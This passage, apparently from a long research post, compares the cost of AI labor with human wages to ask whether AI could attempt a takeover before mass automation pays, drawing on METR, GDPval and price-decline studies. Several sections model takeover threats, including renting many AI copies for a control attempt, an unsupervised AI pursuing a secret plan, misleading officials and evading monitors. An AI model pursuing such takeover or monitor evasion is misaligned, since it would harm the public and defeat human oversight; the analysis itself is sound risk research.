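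As computing becomes plentiful, its price falls, and so does the pay for work that AI has begun to take over. In Restrepo's model, a worker eventually earns no more than the value of the computing that could do the same work. When the supply of computing limits automation, total wages still rise, because people become more valuable in the tasks AI has not yet taken over. Total wages end up higher than in an economy without AI, but their share of output shrinks toward zero because output keeps growing.

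Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that wages could drop before AI can do everything. Suppose machines can do three times as much work as the entire workforce. Machines then make up 75% of total working capacity, and in the basic version of the model, the tipping point comes when they can handle that same share of tasks. Below that point, people are scarce in the tasks that only they can do, and they earn more than a machine would. Above it, there are more people than those tasks need. Some must compete with machines, and since all workers are interchangeable in the model, everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns for the same work. If investment then raises the machines' capacity to nine times that of the workforce, the tipping point moves to 90% and wages can recover. They call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. They add that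 computing may earn very high returns at first, perhaps for a long time, which would keep AI expensive to rent.

Wages normally cannot stay below what people need to survive. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that once AI could replace people in every job, the floor would instead be the cost of running the AI, which could be lower than the cost of feeding a person. Comparative advantage would still leave people something to do, but that work might not pay enough to live on. Barnett put the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He thought faster innovation might raise wages for many years first, and that people could still live well on other income.

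Barnett and Restrepo disagree mainly about whether resources other than computing and human skill are scarce. Restrepo's result that workers gain overall assumes they are not. Barnett expects land and energy to run short. If computers and farms compete for the same land, food could become expensive while wages fall. Restrepo accepts that the argument would fail if other resources were scarce, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

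Automation can also raise wages, which makes the remaining workers easier to undercut. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) shows that when labor's share of income is above a certain level, further automation lowers that share but raises wages.

When firms replace workers probably depends less on changes in wages than on changes in the price of AI. If AI costs fall tenfold a year, a drop in wages from $50 to $25 an hour delays cost parity by less than four months. If AI costs only halve each year, the same drop delays it by a year. A long delay would require scarce computing to keep the price of AI high.

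### Whether parity is a gate

One premise of the argument for an early takeover is that AI must match workers on cost before it can displace them. The studies of computer vision show that cheap inference is not enough to make replacement worthwhile. A firm may still be too small to recover the setup cost, or may need accuracy that only people can provide at a reasonable price.

AI also needs robots to do much of the work people do. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into physical work and "intelligence" work, which someone can do entirely through a computer. Intelligence work may be a large share, since about 60% of US workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. But each kind of work is less useful without the other. Better lesson plans are of limited use without teachers and classrooms, and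 robots and buildings can't be added nearly as quickly as software. In their main simulation, wages rise at first as AI takes over intelligence work, then fall as people crowd into physical jobs. A lack of robots delays J, the date when AI can do most paid work regardless of cost, but it would not delay a takeover that worked by misleading officials, as in Kokotajlo's scenario.

*Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025), a reply to Restrepo, argues that automation could be possible but unprofitable for a long time. It cites a projection by Svanberg and colleagues that people would remain cheaper for some vision tasks for decades, even if AI costs halved every year. Those are the last tasks to become worth automating. In the same simulation, automation was already worthwhile by 2026 for tasks that account for half of vision-task wages. Thompson and colleagues also pointed out that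 the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, was 16%, despite a more than thousandfold increase in spending per task. That example is now out of date, as GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on the next test in the series.

Parity with the wage is not strictly necessary either. Imagine an online store that loses $10,000 an hour when its payment system fails. An engineer who costs $100 an hour needs two hours to repair it, so the failure costs $20,200 in all. An AI that repairs it in 15 minutes limits the lost sales to $2,500. The store should be willing to pay up to $17,700 for the AI, about 88 times the engineer's fee. The replacement condition still works if the value of the extra speed or quality, G, goes on the human side:

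S/V + M + C + E < H + G

Li and colleagues leave G out. Svanberg and colleagues found that doubling the value of the AI's work made little difference, but setup costs dominated their estimates. Where inference is most of the cost, a firm that values the work twice as highly can pay twice as much for each use.

G is probably small for most jobs. Few employers would pay several times a clerk's wage to have the payroll ready a day early, so displacing workers across the economy still requires AI that costs about as much as they do. But customers with urgent or unusually valuable problems give developers a reason to build and run AI that costs far more than a wage. If there were enough of those problems, an expensive system could cover its costs through legitimate work, and it would exist well before AI was cheap enough for payroll.

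### A buyer who wants control

Every buyer of AI in these models wants to cut costs or produce more. None of the models includes someone who buys computing to gain power, or an AI with its own aims. The models can therefore help estimate J + L but not K. Thompson and colleagues come closest, warning that the wealth of AI companies' shareholders could turn into overwhelming political power. But in their account that power comes from the profits of automation, which means much of the automation would have to happen first.

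Adding a buyer who wants control changes who gets scarce computing. In the bookkeeping example, chips rent for $200 an hour and no bookkeeping firm can afford them. A risk-neutral buyer who saw a 1% chance of gaining control worth $10 trillion would pay up to $100 billion for the attempt. That would rent about 230,000 copies for 90 days, if the buyer had the money and could find enough chips.

A shortage of computing keeps the price of running AI high, which delays displacement and limits a takeover attempt with a fixed budget to a small number of copies. At $200 an hour per copy, $216 million is enough to rent 500 copies for 90 days. At $1 an hour it is enough to rent 100,000, but by then AI bookkeeping is also far cheaper than a bookkeeper.

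## Benchmark measurements of AI cost against human cost

For some kinds of work, researchers have directly measured the ratio of AI cost to human cost. They give people and AI models the same tasks, record what each costs, and check whether the results are good enough. Repeating these measurements with new models also tests one premise of the argument for an early takeover, that a new ability is expensive to run when it first appears. Published ratios range from about 0.0002 to well above 1, largely because researchers treat failed attempts and human checking differently.

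### The cost of a success

The idea of cost-of-pass, an attempt's cost divided by its chance of success, comes from *Cost-of-Pass* by Erol, El and colleagues (2025). Suppose an engineer who costs $120 an hour would need two hours to fix a bug. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, charges $3 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time. The cost-of-pass is

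$3 / 0.4 = $7.50

The engineer would cost $240, so the cost ratio is about 0.03. If the agent never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite.

The formula assumes that every attempt at a problem has the same chance of success. This can be badly misleading when the success rate is an average over many problems. An agent that fixes 40% of bugs may always fix the same four in ten and never fix the other six, so paying for retries on those six wastes money. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost-of-pass for each problem separately, and use a human expert's cost wherever the expert is cheaper than the best model. Suppose there are ten such bugs and someone knows in advance which ones the agent can handle. The agent fixes four for $3 each and the engineer fixes six for $240 each. The average cost is $145.20 per bug, and the cost ratio is about 0.6 rather than 0.03.

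A more capable model can therefore lower the average cost even if its tokens are more expensive. On problems from a US mathematics competition, Erol and colleagues put the average cost at $15.33 with the small model Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with OpenAI's o3-mini. Both figures assume that an expert solves any problem the model cannot solve for less than the expert would charge. They also ran several non-reasoning models three or four times on each question and took the most common answer, but this saved no money on any of six test sets.

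### Ord's hourly costs

METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks AI can complete, but not what completing them costs. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord noted that over seven years, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and had come to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. If the cost and length of tasks both triple every year, AI stays equally competitive with people, but if cost grows faster than length, each new record is further from what an employer would pay for.

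Ord calculated a model's "hourly" cost by dividing the cost of completing a task at the model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon in human working hours. If a model costs $26 to run on a task that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $13, even if the model finishes in ten minutes.

METR could not provide the figures directly because it runs each model until performance stops improving, sometimes spending many times more than it needs to. Ord instead used a chart METR published with its GPT-5 evaluation, which plots the time horizon each model reaches against the amount it may spend per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost, such as $10 for a one-hour task and $100 for a ten-hour task, lie on a straight diagonal line.

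For each model, Ord found the cheapest of these lines that its curve touched and called the point of contact the "sweet spot". Below that budget, doubling the spending more than doubles the time horizon, and above it the returns diminish. The sweet spots ranged from $0.40 an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 an hour for the human engineers.

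Costs were much higher near the limit of what each model could do. Grok 4's cost rose from $0.40 an hour to $13 an hour at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks of two hours. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times as much as an engineer, and still failed half the time.

Ord also marked a "saturation point" for each model, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At both the sweet spots and the saturation points, models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. He concluded that what AI can do in principle will diverge from what is economical, and that practical use will fall further and further behind METR's trend. If so, AI would cost more than people when it first gained a new software ability, and each generation of models would take longer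 to reach cost parity.

Ord suspected that the true costs of o3 and GPT-5 could be several times lower than METR's estimates, which were based on the prices of o1, an older and more expensive OpenAI model. He also cautioned that the correlation was weak and covered only a few models. He has said that the data were enough to raise the question but not really to answer it. Epoch AI added that every model in the analysis was among the best available when it came out, so the analysis doesn't account for how much cheaper the same performance becomes afterward.

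### Dividing a budget by a horizon

In 2026 Woodruff published a reply to Ord on LessWrong that used METR's data to reach the opposite conclusion. Woodruff's main objection is that Ord's hourly cost isn't the cost of any actual set of tasks.

To draw its chart, METR ran each model once with a fixed budget. To work out how the model would have done with a lower spending cap, it counted every run that had not finished within that cap as a failure. At each cap, a curve relates the model's success rate to task length, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

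Suppose that with a $2 cap, a model passes most one-hour tasks and no four-hour tasks, and the curve crosses 50% at one hour. With a $10 cap, it also passes some of the four-hour tasks. The one-hour tasks cost no more than before, but the extra successes shift the whole curve, which now crosses 50% at, say, 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides the $10 cap by 1.6 hours, but the model needed the $10 for the four-hour tasks and may have spent only about a dollar on a typical 1.6-hour task.

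Woodruff found that this had happened with GPT-5. When GPT-5 succeeded at tasks that take people one to two hours, the median cost was $1.29. Under Ord's method, the cap has to be more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. For a task of an hour and a half, these amounts work out to $0.86 an hour and at least $6.67 an hour. Raising the cap above $10 increased GPT-5's horizon from about two hours to about three and a half, mostly because of successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours.

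Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64 across the models Woodruff checked. Because the factor varies so much between models, the error could create a trend or hide one, which a constant factor would not do.

The objection is convincing. A cap is the most a buyer might have to pay for one task, which is useful to know, but comparing it with a wage makes little sense. The objection also undermines the comparison most favorable to an early takeover, o3's $350 against the engineer's $120.

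### A ratio of about 3%

Woodruff's own estimates use each model's successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% time horizon. The cost ratio for each run is the cost of its tokens at the model's price, divided by what a person would have cost for the same task. For current frontier models the median ratio was roughly 3%, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Longer tasks did not have higher ratios than shorter ones either.

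A low median could still hide a problem if the most impressive successes were the expensive ones. Woodruff therefore calculated an "affordable" time horizon, the longest task for which

P(pass) × P(affordable, given a pass) ≥ 0.5

If an engineer is paid $120 an hour and the AI is capped at 1/32 of human cost, the AI's cap is $7.50 for a task that takes the engineer two hours. If it passes 60% of such tasks, and 90% of those passes cost less than $7.50, then 54% of its attempts both pass and stay within the cap, so the affordable horizon is at least two hours. The horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with caps from 1/4 to 1/32 of human cost, and with no cap. Even at the slower rate, it grows about twelvefold in a year. The tightest caps excluded some models, but enough recent ones qualified to keep the growth rate about the same.

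The 3% figure includes only successful runs. A buyer also has to pay for failures, and models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks. At a 50% success rate, there is one failure for every success, so the buyer pays for one failed run with each successful one. If both cost 3% of human pay, the total is 6%. If failures cost five times as much because the agent keeps trying, it is 18%. A failed run would have to cost about 32 times as much as a successful one before AI cost as much as a person. When Woodruff included failures, the median ratio of AI cost to human cost rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models. The ratios also stayed well below 1 for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, although o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive there.

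The prices are also estimates. METR's data mostly give only a total number of tokens, so Woodruff averaged each model's input and output prices, which assumes equal numbers of input and output tokens. The estimates matched the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks. METR also ran models with different software around them, which makes comparisons between models less reliable. None of this is likely to raise the AI cost from 3% of the human cost to 100%. A more serious limit is that these are well-defined software tasks, and their costs may be a poor guide to the cost of other work, such as negotiating a contract.

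### Ord's response and the two kinds of rising cost

Ord commented on a draft of Woodruff's reply, but his clearest public response to this line of criticism came earlier, in February 2026. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, had argued that the cost of running AI rises for two reasons. The first is that AI takes on larger tasks. An agent doing a job twice as long will use roughly twice as many tokens, just as a person would charge for twice as many hours, so the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays the same. The second is that AI uses more compute relative to the human cost of the job, and only this moves it toward being unaffordable. Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 had mostly come without such an increase. One likely exception was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where some of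 the key advances were probably in making good use of far more compute.

Ord replied that both of his reference points could still become more expensive per hour, even if each new model beat the last at every budget. Greenblatt then pointed out, and Ord accepted, that METR's curves show what happens when someone stops an agent early, which can be much worse than what the agent could have done with a small budget. An agent told that it has $2 might write a quick solution, while one expecting to spend $50 might use the first $2 reading the files and would score nothing if stopped there.

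METR draws a similar distinction in its note on metrics and recommends that researchers tell both people and agents their budget in advance. Until someone runs that experiment, the left-hand side of the chart probably overstates the cost of AI. Woodruff's estimates are the better guide to the cost of software tasks that AI completes successfully, and they suggest that AI already cost much less than people when it first became able to do them.

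### Paying for review and rework

Passing runs in METR's data have already met a test for success, but employers often have no such test, so somebody has to review the work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) added the cost of this review for tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, finance and journalism. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Other experts then compared the AI's output with a human professional's without being told which was which.

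The cost comparison uses 220 of these tasks. A professional needed 404 minutes on average, which cost $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing the AI's work took 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 produced better work than the professional 39% of the time, and its inference cost about 76 cents per task.

Counting inference alone, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than a person. Patwardhan and colleagues then considered a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task from scratch if it isn't good enough. With M for inference, C for checking, H for the human cost and w for the model's win rate, the expected cost is

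M + C + (1 − w) × H = $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

This is only 1.18 times cheaper than doing the task without AI. If the professional keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough, the expected cost is (M + C)/w, or about $222, which is 1.63 times cheaper. The table gives the results for four OpenAI models as cost ratios.

| Model | Win rate | Inference only | One try, then redo | Retry until good enough |
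|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.0002 | 1.11 | 1.89 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 0.0008 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 0.002 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o has the cheapest inference of the four models, but it is the only one that costs more than having a person do the task. Reviewing a model's output costs 24% as much as having a person do the task, so trying a model once saves money only if it wins more than 24% of the time, even if inference is free. The ratio of AI cost to human cost is 0.85 for GPT-5. Free inference would barely change that ratio, and making inference 50 times as expensive would raise it to only about 0.95.

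These estimates probably exaggerate the cost of using AI. They count a task as a failure whenever the expert preferred the human version, even if the AI's was usable. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing entries, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". A firm that redid only those would redo about 18% of all tasks, for a cost ratio of about 0.42. Reviewers also get faster with practice, and the comparison leaves out the cost of reviewing human work. Other factors could make AI more expensive than estimated. The comparison leaves out the cost of serious mistakes, and about 3% of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The model also did worse when given less background information, and real assignments often come with less than these did.

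The lag to parity for this kind of work therefore depends mostly on quality. If a later model won 80% of the time at the same running cost, the ratio for one try would fall to 0.44.

An AI system acting for itself would not pay a professional $86 to review each piece of work, so its costs for the same task would be much closer to the 76 cents than to the $307. There could therefore be a period when AI is too expensive for employers, who need supervision, but cheap enough to use in large quantities without it. That would help an AI trying to take over only if the errors were tolerable, and an unsupervised system that did inferior work 61% of the time would be bad at carrying out a secret plan.

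### Open-ended work and the expenditure horizon

Many valuable jobs don't have a point at which they are finished. An engineer can always try to make a program run a little faster, and the question for an employer is whether the next thousand dollars should go to the engineer or to an AI agent. METR (2026) proposed the "expenditure horizon" for such work. Let A(x) be the improvement that an agent makes with a budget of x dollars, and P(x) the improvement that a person makes with the same budget. The expenditure horizon is the largest x for which

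A(x) ≥ P(x)

For example, suppose an agent with $1,000 makes a program 5% faster and an engineer with $1,000 makes it 2% faster. With $4,000, both make it 8% faster, and with any larger budget the engineer does better, so the expenditure horizon is $4,000.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their improvements had together taken about 140 hours and reduced the training time by 9.8%. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates of the effort behind other entries and arrived at about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

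METR then gave agents based on six models up to $10,000 each for inference and experiments, and had them work on a version from March 2026 that took about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster by the end of its run, while GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a gain of about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, a person with $10,000 would make training about 4% faster.

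So AI was cheaper than people for the first few thousand dollars of this work and more expensive after that. METR thinks this is because agents are good at finding only certain kinds of improvement, and once they have found those, another run adds little. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted about 70% of them. If takeover planning were like this, spending more on agents would produce more versions of the same mediocre plan instead of a better one.

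The dollar figures are very uncertain. If a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human labor, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The contributors' estimates leave out much of the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas, which one of them put at about 500 hours over a year. Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, probably because METR gave each agent constant access to 32 chips and the agents used them wastefully. METR thinks a more efficient setup would cut costs without much changing the horizon or the largest gains.

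The models METR tested are also out of date. The Decoder pointed out that METR left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and developers have released stronger ones since. An agent that beat people at every budget would have no expenditure horizon, because the two curves would never cross. METR says that if this were true throughout the work of leading AI developers, AI research would count as automated by many definitions.

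### Budgets beyond the tests

If a new ability costs 3% of the human price on the day it appears, L is zero for that ability, and the gap J + L − K becomes J − K. Running costs would then give a takeover no head start, and the order of events would depend on which skills AI gained first. The evidence that new abilities start out cheaper than human work is good for software tasks with clear tests, but weaker for professional work that people have to check. In the NanoGPT contest, getting more than a small improvement from the agents METR tested would have cost more than the human price.

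K, however, is the date when takeover-relevant capability exists at any price, and a low ratio of AI cost to human cost can also mean that nobody has tried spending more. If an AI costs 3% as much as a human, a tester could spend about 33 times as much on it before reaching parity. Woodruff expects that extra spending would make some abilities arrive earlier than METR's trend alone implies. Woodruff also accepts that the first AI with human-level intelligence may cost more than human labor, but expects cheap versions to follow soon after.

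Larger budgets seem to matter on some tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimates that, on software jobs that are easy to check, AI's 50% time horizon in March 2026 would have been between a month and several years if its budget for tokens and experiments matched the cost of a person doing the same job. GPT-5's 50% horizon in METR's data was about three and a half hours, though newer models and easier checking explain part of the difference. The horizon for 90% reliability would be much shorter than the 50% estimate. AI can also first gain an ability when using it costs far more than hiring a person. In 2025 Ord noted that o3 had cost about $30,000 per task on abstract puzzles that his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes.

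Paying for repeated attempts can get a model through tasks longer than its time horizon, but the cost of each success depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, a task might be ten times as long as the model's 50% horizon, with each attempt costing 3% of what a person would be paid to do it. If the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of work, the chance of success is one-half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024, and a success costs about 31 times as much as a person. If the risk declines as the work goes on, the chance might be closer to 1 in 16, and a success would cost about half as much as a person. Having a professional review every attempt at GDPval's rate would raise this lower figure to more than four times the cost of a person.

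A group trying to seize a government would be unlikely to get sixteen attempts, so the relevant cost is that of making a single run very likely to succeed. METR observes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, and a takeover attempt is an extreme case of this. None of these tests measures the cost of reaching such reliability in persuading officials or evading a monitor.

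## Price records: how long a new capability stays expensive

When AI first gains an ability, using it sometimes costs far more than paying a person, as it did when o3 solved abstract puzzles. How long the ability stays too expensive for employers depends on the size of that gap and how fast the price falls. Researchers estimate the rate of decline by choosing a fixed level of performance, such as 75% on an exam, and finding the cheapest way to reach it at different dates.

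### The cheapest way to reach a fixed score

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023 (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). At that rate, about 8% of the original cost remains after a year, which is roughly a 13-fold drop. The estimate is based on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. It tracks the cheapest way to get each score, because buyers can often save money by switching models, shortening the reasoning or limiting the tokens.

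*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, a version of o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less. That drop is unusually steep, since a 13-fold yearly fall would have cut the cost only about 47-fold over 18 months. On average, costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles.

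Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the tokens it used on a benchmark by their price, taken from current and archived price lists. They then estimated the trend using only the models that had improved on earlier ones in score or cost.

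| Benchmark | Yearly fall | 90% interval | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the three to paid work, but its interval is so wide that the price may not have fallen at all. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell almost 32-fold a year at the highest levels of performance and only 1.7-fold at the lowest. Adamczewski (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, had found an even wider range for token prices, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

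Other evidence on coding suggests that costs fall faster than the SWE-bench data indicate. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* gives a rate equivalent to a roughly 64-fold fall in a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general benchmarks.

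A single release can cut the price by much more than these averages imply. Artificial Analysis published its first tests of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. By September 29, it had found that GPT-6.1 Sol came within a point of Astra's score at $0.72 a task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. On November 17, less than eleven weeks after the first Astra tests, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of its cost.

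However, Astra may have been poor value at launch. Its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the two models the same score. By that measure, Astra offered existing performance at a higher price. On the tests Artificial Analysis was using by the end of the month, GPT-5.6 Sol scored six points lower, which would make Astra's performance new. The choice of tests therefore affects both the date recorded for a new capability and its initial price.

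### Why prices fall

Better hardware explains a small part of the decline. It cuts the cost of a given amount of computing by about 30% a year, which makes AI about 1.4 times cheaper.

To isolate the effect of better software, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. The price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond with these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by the hardware gain leaves a fall of about 3.2-fold a year from better software.

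In an earlier LessWrong post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues divided the software gains into two kinds. Some techniques let a model reach the same quality while using fewer of its internal numbers for each token. Distillation, for example, trains a small model to imitate a large one. Other techniques make each number cheaper to use, for example by storing intermediate results instead of computing them again.

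Competition probably explains much of the remaining fall. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when AI first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to offer a new level of performance can briefly charge a premium, which shrinks as rivals catch up. Gundlach and colleagues note that competition stops lowering prices once they are close to cost, while technical progress can continue.

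Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute. The extra training is worthwhile for a model that will do billions of tasks, but not for one that will run in ten copies for 90 days. It may also be impossible at first, because if training the first AI able to do most jobs took most of the available hardware, its developer could not train a successor with ten times as much compute.

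### Why record performance gets more expensive

According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the record-holding model on the same benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year while the price of a fixed score fell. Suppose the best model in one year scores 80% on an exam for $100. A year later, another model can score 80% for $10, a tenth of the earlier cost. But the new record of 81% takes 100 times as much computing as that cheaper run, so it costs $1,000, ten times as much as the old record did.

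The questions on these benchmarks stay the same, so the cost of record performance rose relative to what a person would charge to answer them. Greenblatt's objection to Ord's argument about hourly costs, that AI was taking on longer tasks, can't explain this increase.

New records may not always require heavy spending. Gundlach and colleagues looked at only models below a fixed cost and found that progress leveled off on GPQA Diamond but was about as fast as without the limit on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. They suggest that better training may have improved mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of inference. Only five to seven models set records on each benchmark in their data, so the 3- to 18-fold range is a rough estimate.

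The cost of using AI can also rise and still be far below a wage. Thirty cents for an answer to a PhD-level science question is much less than a scientist would charge. These price records therefore help estimate how fast a high price would fall, but they don't show that general-purpose AI labor will start out expensive.

### The lag to parity

Let R be the cost ratio when AI can first do a job, and let f be the factor by which the AI's cost falls each year. If the human cost stays the same, the ratio after t years is

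R / fᵗ

Parity comes when this equals 1, or fᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives the lag:

L = ln(R) / ln(f)

If R is 1 or less, AI costs no more than people from the start, so L is zero. Woodruff's 3% ratio for software tasks is an example.

The table applies the formula to three starting ratios. A ratio of 3 is close to Ord's highest estimate for o3, an estimate that Woodruff's criticism undermines. A ratio of 200 compares Kokotajlo's $10,000 an hour with a $50 wage. A ratio of 2,500 compares his million-dollar-a-day system with a $400 working day, assuming the system does only one person's work. The last column uses Roodman and Bye's finding that the decline slows. It assumes ln(f) falls linearly for two years, from the 75-fold rate to the 4.7-fold rate, and then stays there.

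| Starting cost ratio | 13-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 75-fold, slowing to 4.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 months | 8 months | 3 months |
| 200 | 2.1 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 2,500 | 3.1 years | 4.9 years | 3.3 years |

Even very high starting prices produce lags of only a few years. Making the first system ten times more expensive adds 11 months to the lag if prices fall by a factor of 13 each year, and 17 months if they fall by a factor of 5.

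The lag before a new capability falls to the human price would grow if each new capability started out more expensive than the last. If the starting ratio of AI price to human price tripled every year, and the price of each capability then fell tenfold a year, each year's new capabilities would take almost six months longer to reach parity than the previous year's. This would only matter for capabilities that start above the human price.

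### How late takeover skills could arrive

Let D be the delay between the first AI able to do general human work and the first able to take over. In the earlier notation, D = K − J. The gap between the date when takeover becomes possible and the date when mass automation begins to pay is therefore

J + L − K = L − D

Takeover-relevant capability comes before mass automation pays only if D, the delay between general work skills and takeover skills, is shorter than L, the time AI labor takes to fall to the human price. For example, if general-purpose AI labor starts at 200 times the human price and gets 13 times cheaper each year, L is 2.1 years. If takeover skills arrive one year after general work skills, takeover becomes possible about 13 months before mass automation pays. If they arrive three years after, takeover becomes possible about 11 months after mass automation pays.

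The condition D < L is equivalent to

R > fᴰ

If the price of AI labor falls 13-fold each year, it will still cost more than human labor after one year only if it starts at more than 13 times the human price. The starting price must be more than 169 times the human price for the gap to last two years, and more than about 2,200 times for three. With a 5-fold yearly fall, the thresholds are 5, 25 and 125 times. A takeover before AI labor becomes cheaper than human labor therefore requires either very expensive first systems or takeover skills that arrive soon after general work skills.

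If AI labor costs less than people from the start, L is zero, and takeover comes first only if D is negative. D could be negative because most jobs include tasks that a takeover might not require.

Faster AI progress would not necessarily change the order. Suppose AI automates much of AI research and all progress doubles in speed, so that the price falls 169-fold a year instead of 13-fold. That halves L, and if it also halves D, the order stays the same and the gap between them is half as long.

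### A much slower estimate

All these lags depend on f, and one careful study finds a much lower value. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a capability score for each of 782 models from their benchmark results. The study then compared those scores with posted prices, using the equation

log p = α + βθ + δ + ε

Here p is the price per million tokens, θ is the model's capability, δ is a separate effect for each month, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. The change in δ from one month to the next is the change in price for models of equal capability.

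From January 2025 to July 2026, this price fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), which is only a 1.7-fold improvement each year. If the cost of AI labor fell at that rate, AI that started out costing 3 times as much as human labor would take more than two years to reach parity, and AI that started at 200 times would take about ten. An early takeover would then be possible even if takeover skills arrived many years after general work skills.

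But Zhu measured the price of tokens across the whole market. An employer can choose the cheapest model that does a particular job well enough, and cares about the cost of the finished work rather than the price of each token. Roodman's estimate follows the cheapest option and includes savings from using fewer tokens, so it is closer to the quantity used in the lag formula. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu applied those counts to earlier months. The resulting task prices covered only 14 of the 87 models in Epoch AI's data on the cheapest options, and Zhu concluded that these prices could not be used to test the 13-fold figure.

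The study does show that the decline was uneven. Companies rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so nearly all of the decline came when new models were released. Half of it came in February and September 2025, and prices did not fall measurably from January to July 2026. A five-month lag could therefore become two months or a year, depending on when the next suitable model comes out.

Prices at the cheap end of the market can fall even when Zhu's average does not change. *TideSand* (2026), a paper on the computing costs of AI agents, compares models that score at least 50% on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The cheapest one released in November 2025 cost $4.50 per million tokens, and the cheapest released in July 2026 cost 11 cents, about one-fortieth as much. This comparison does not account for how many tokens each model uses.

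### Cheaper models that can do less

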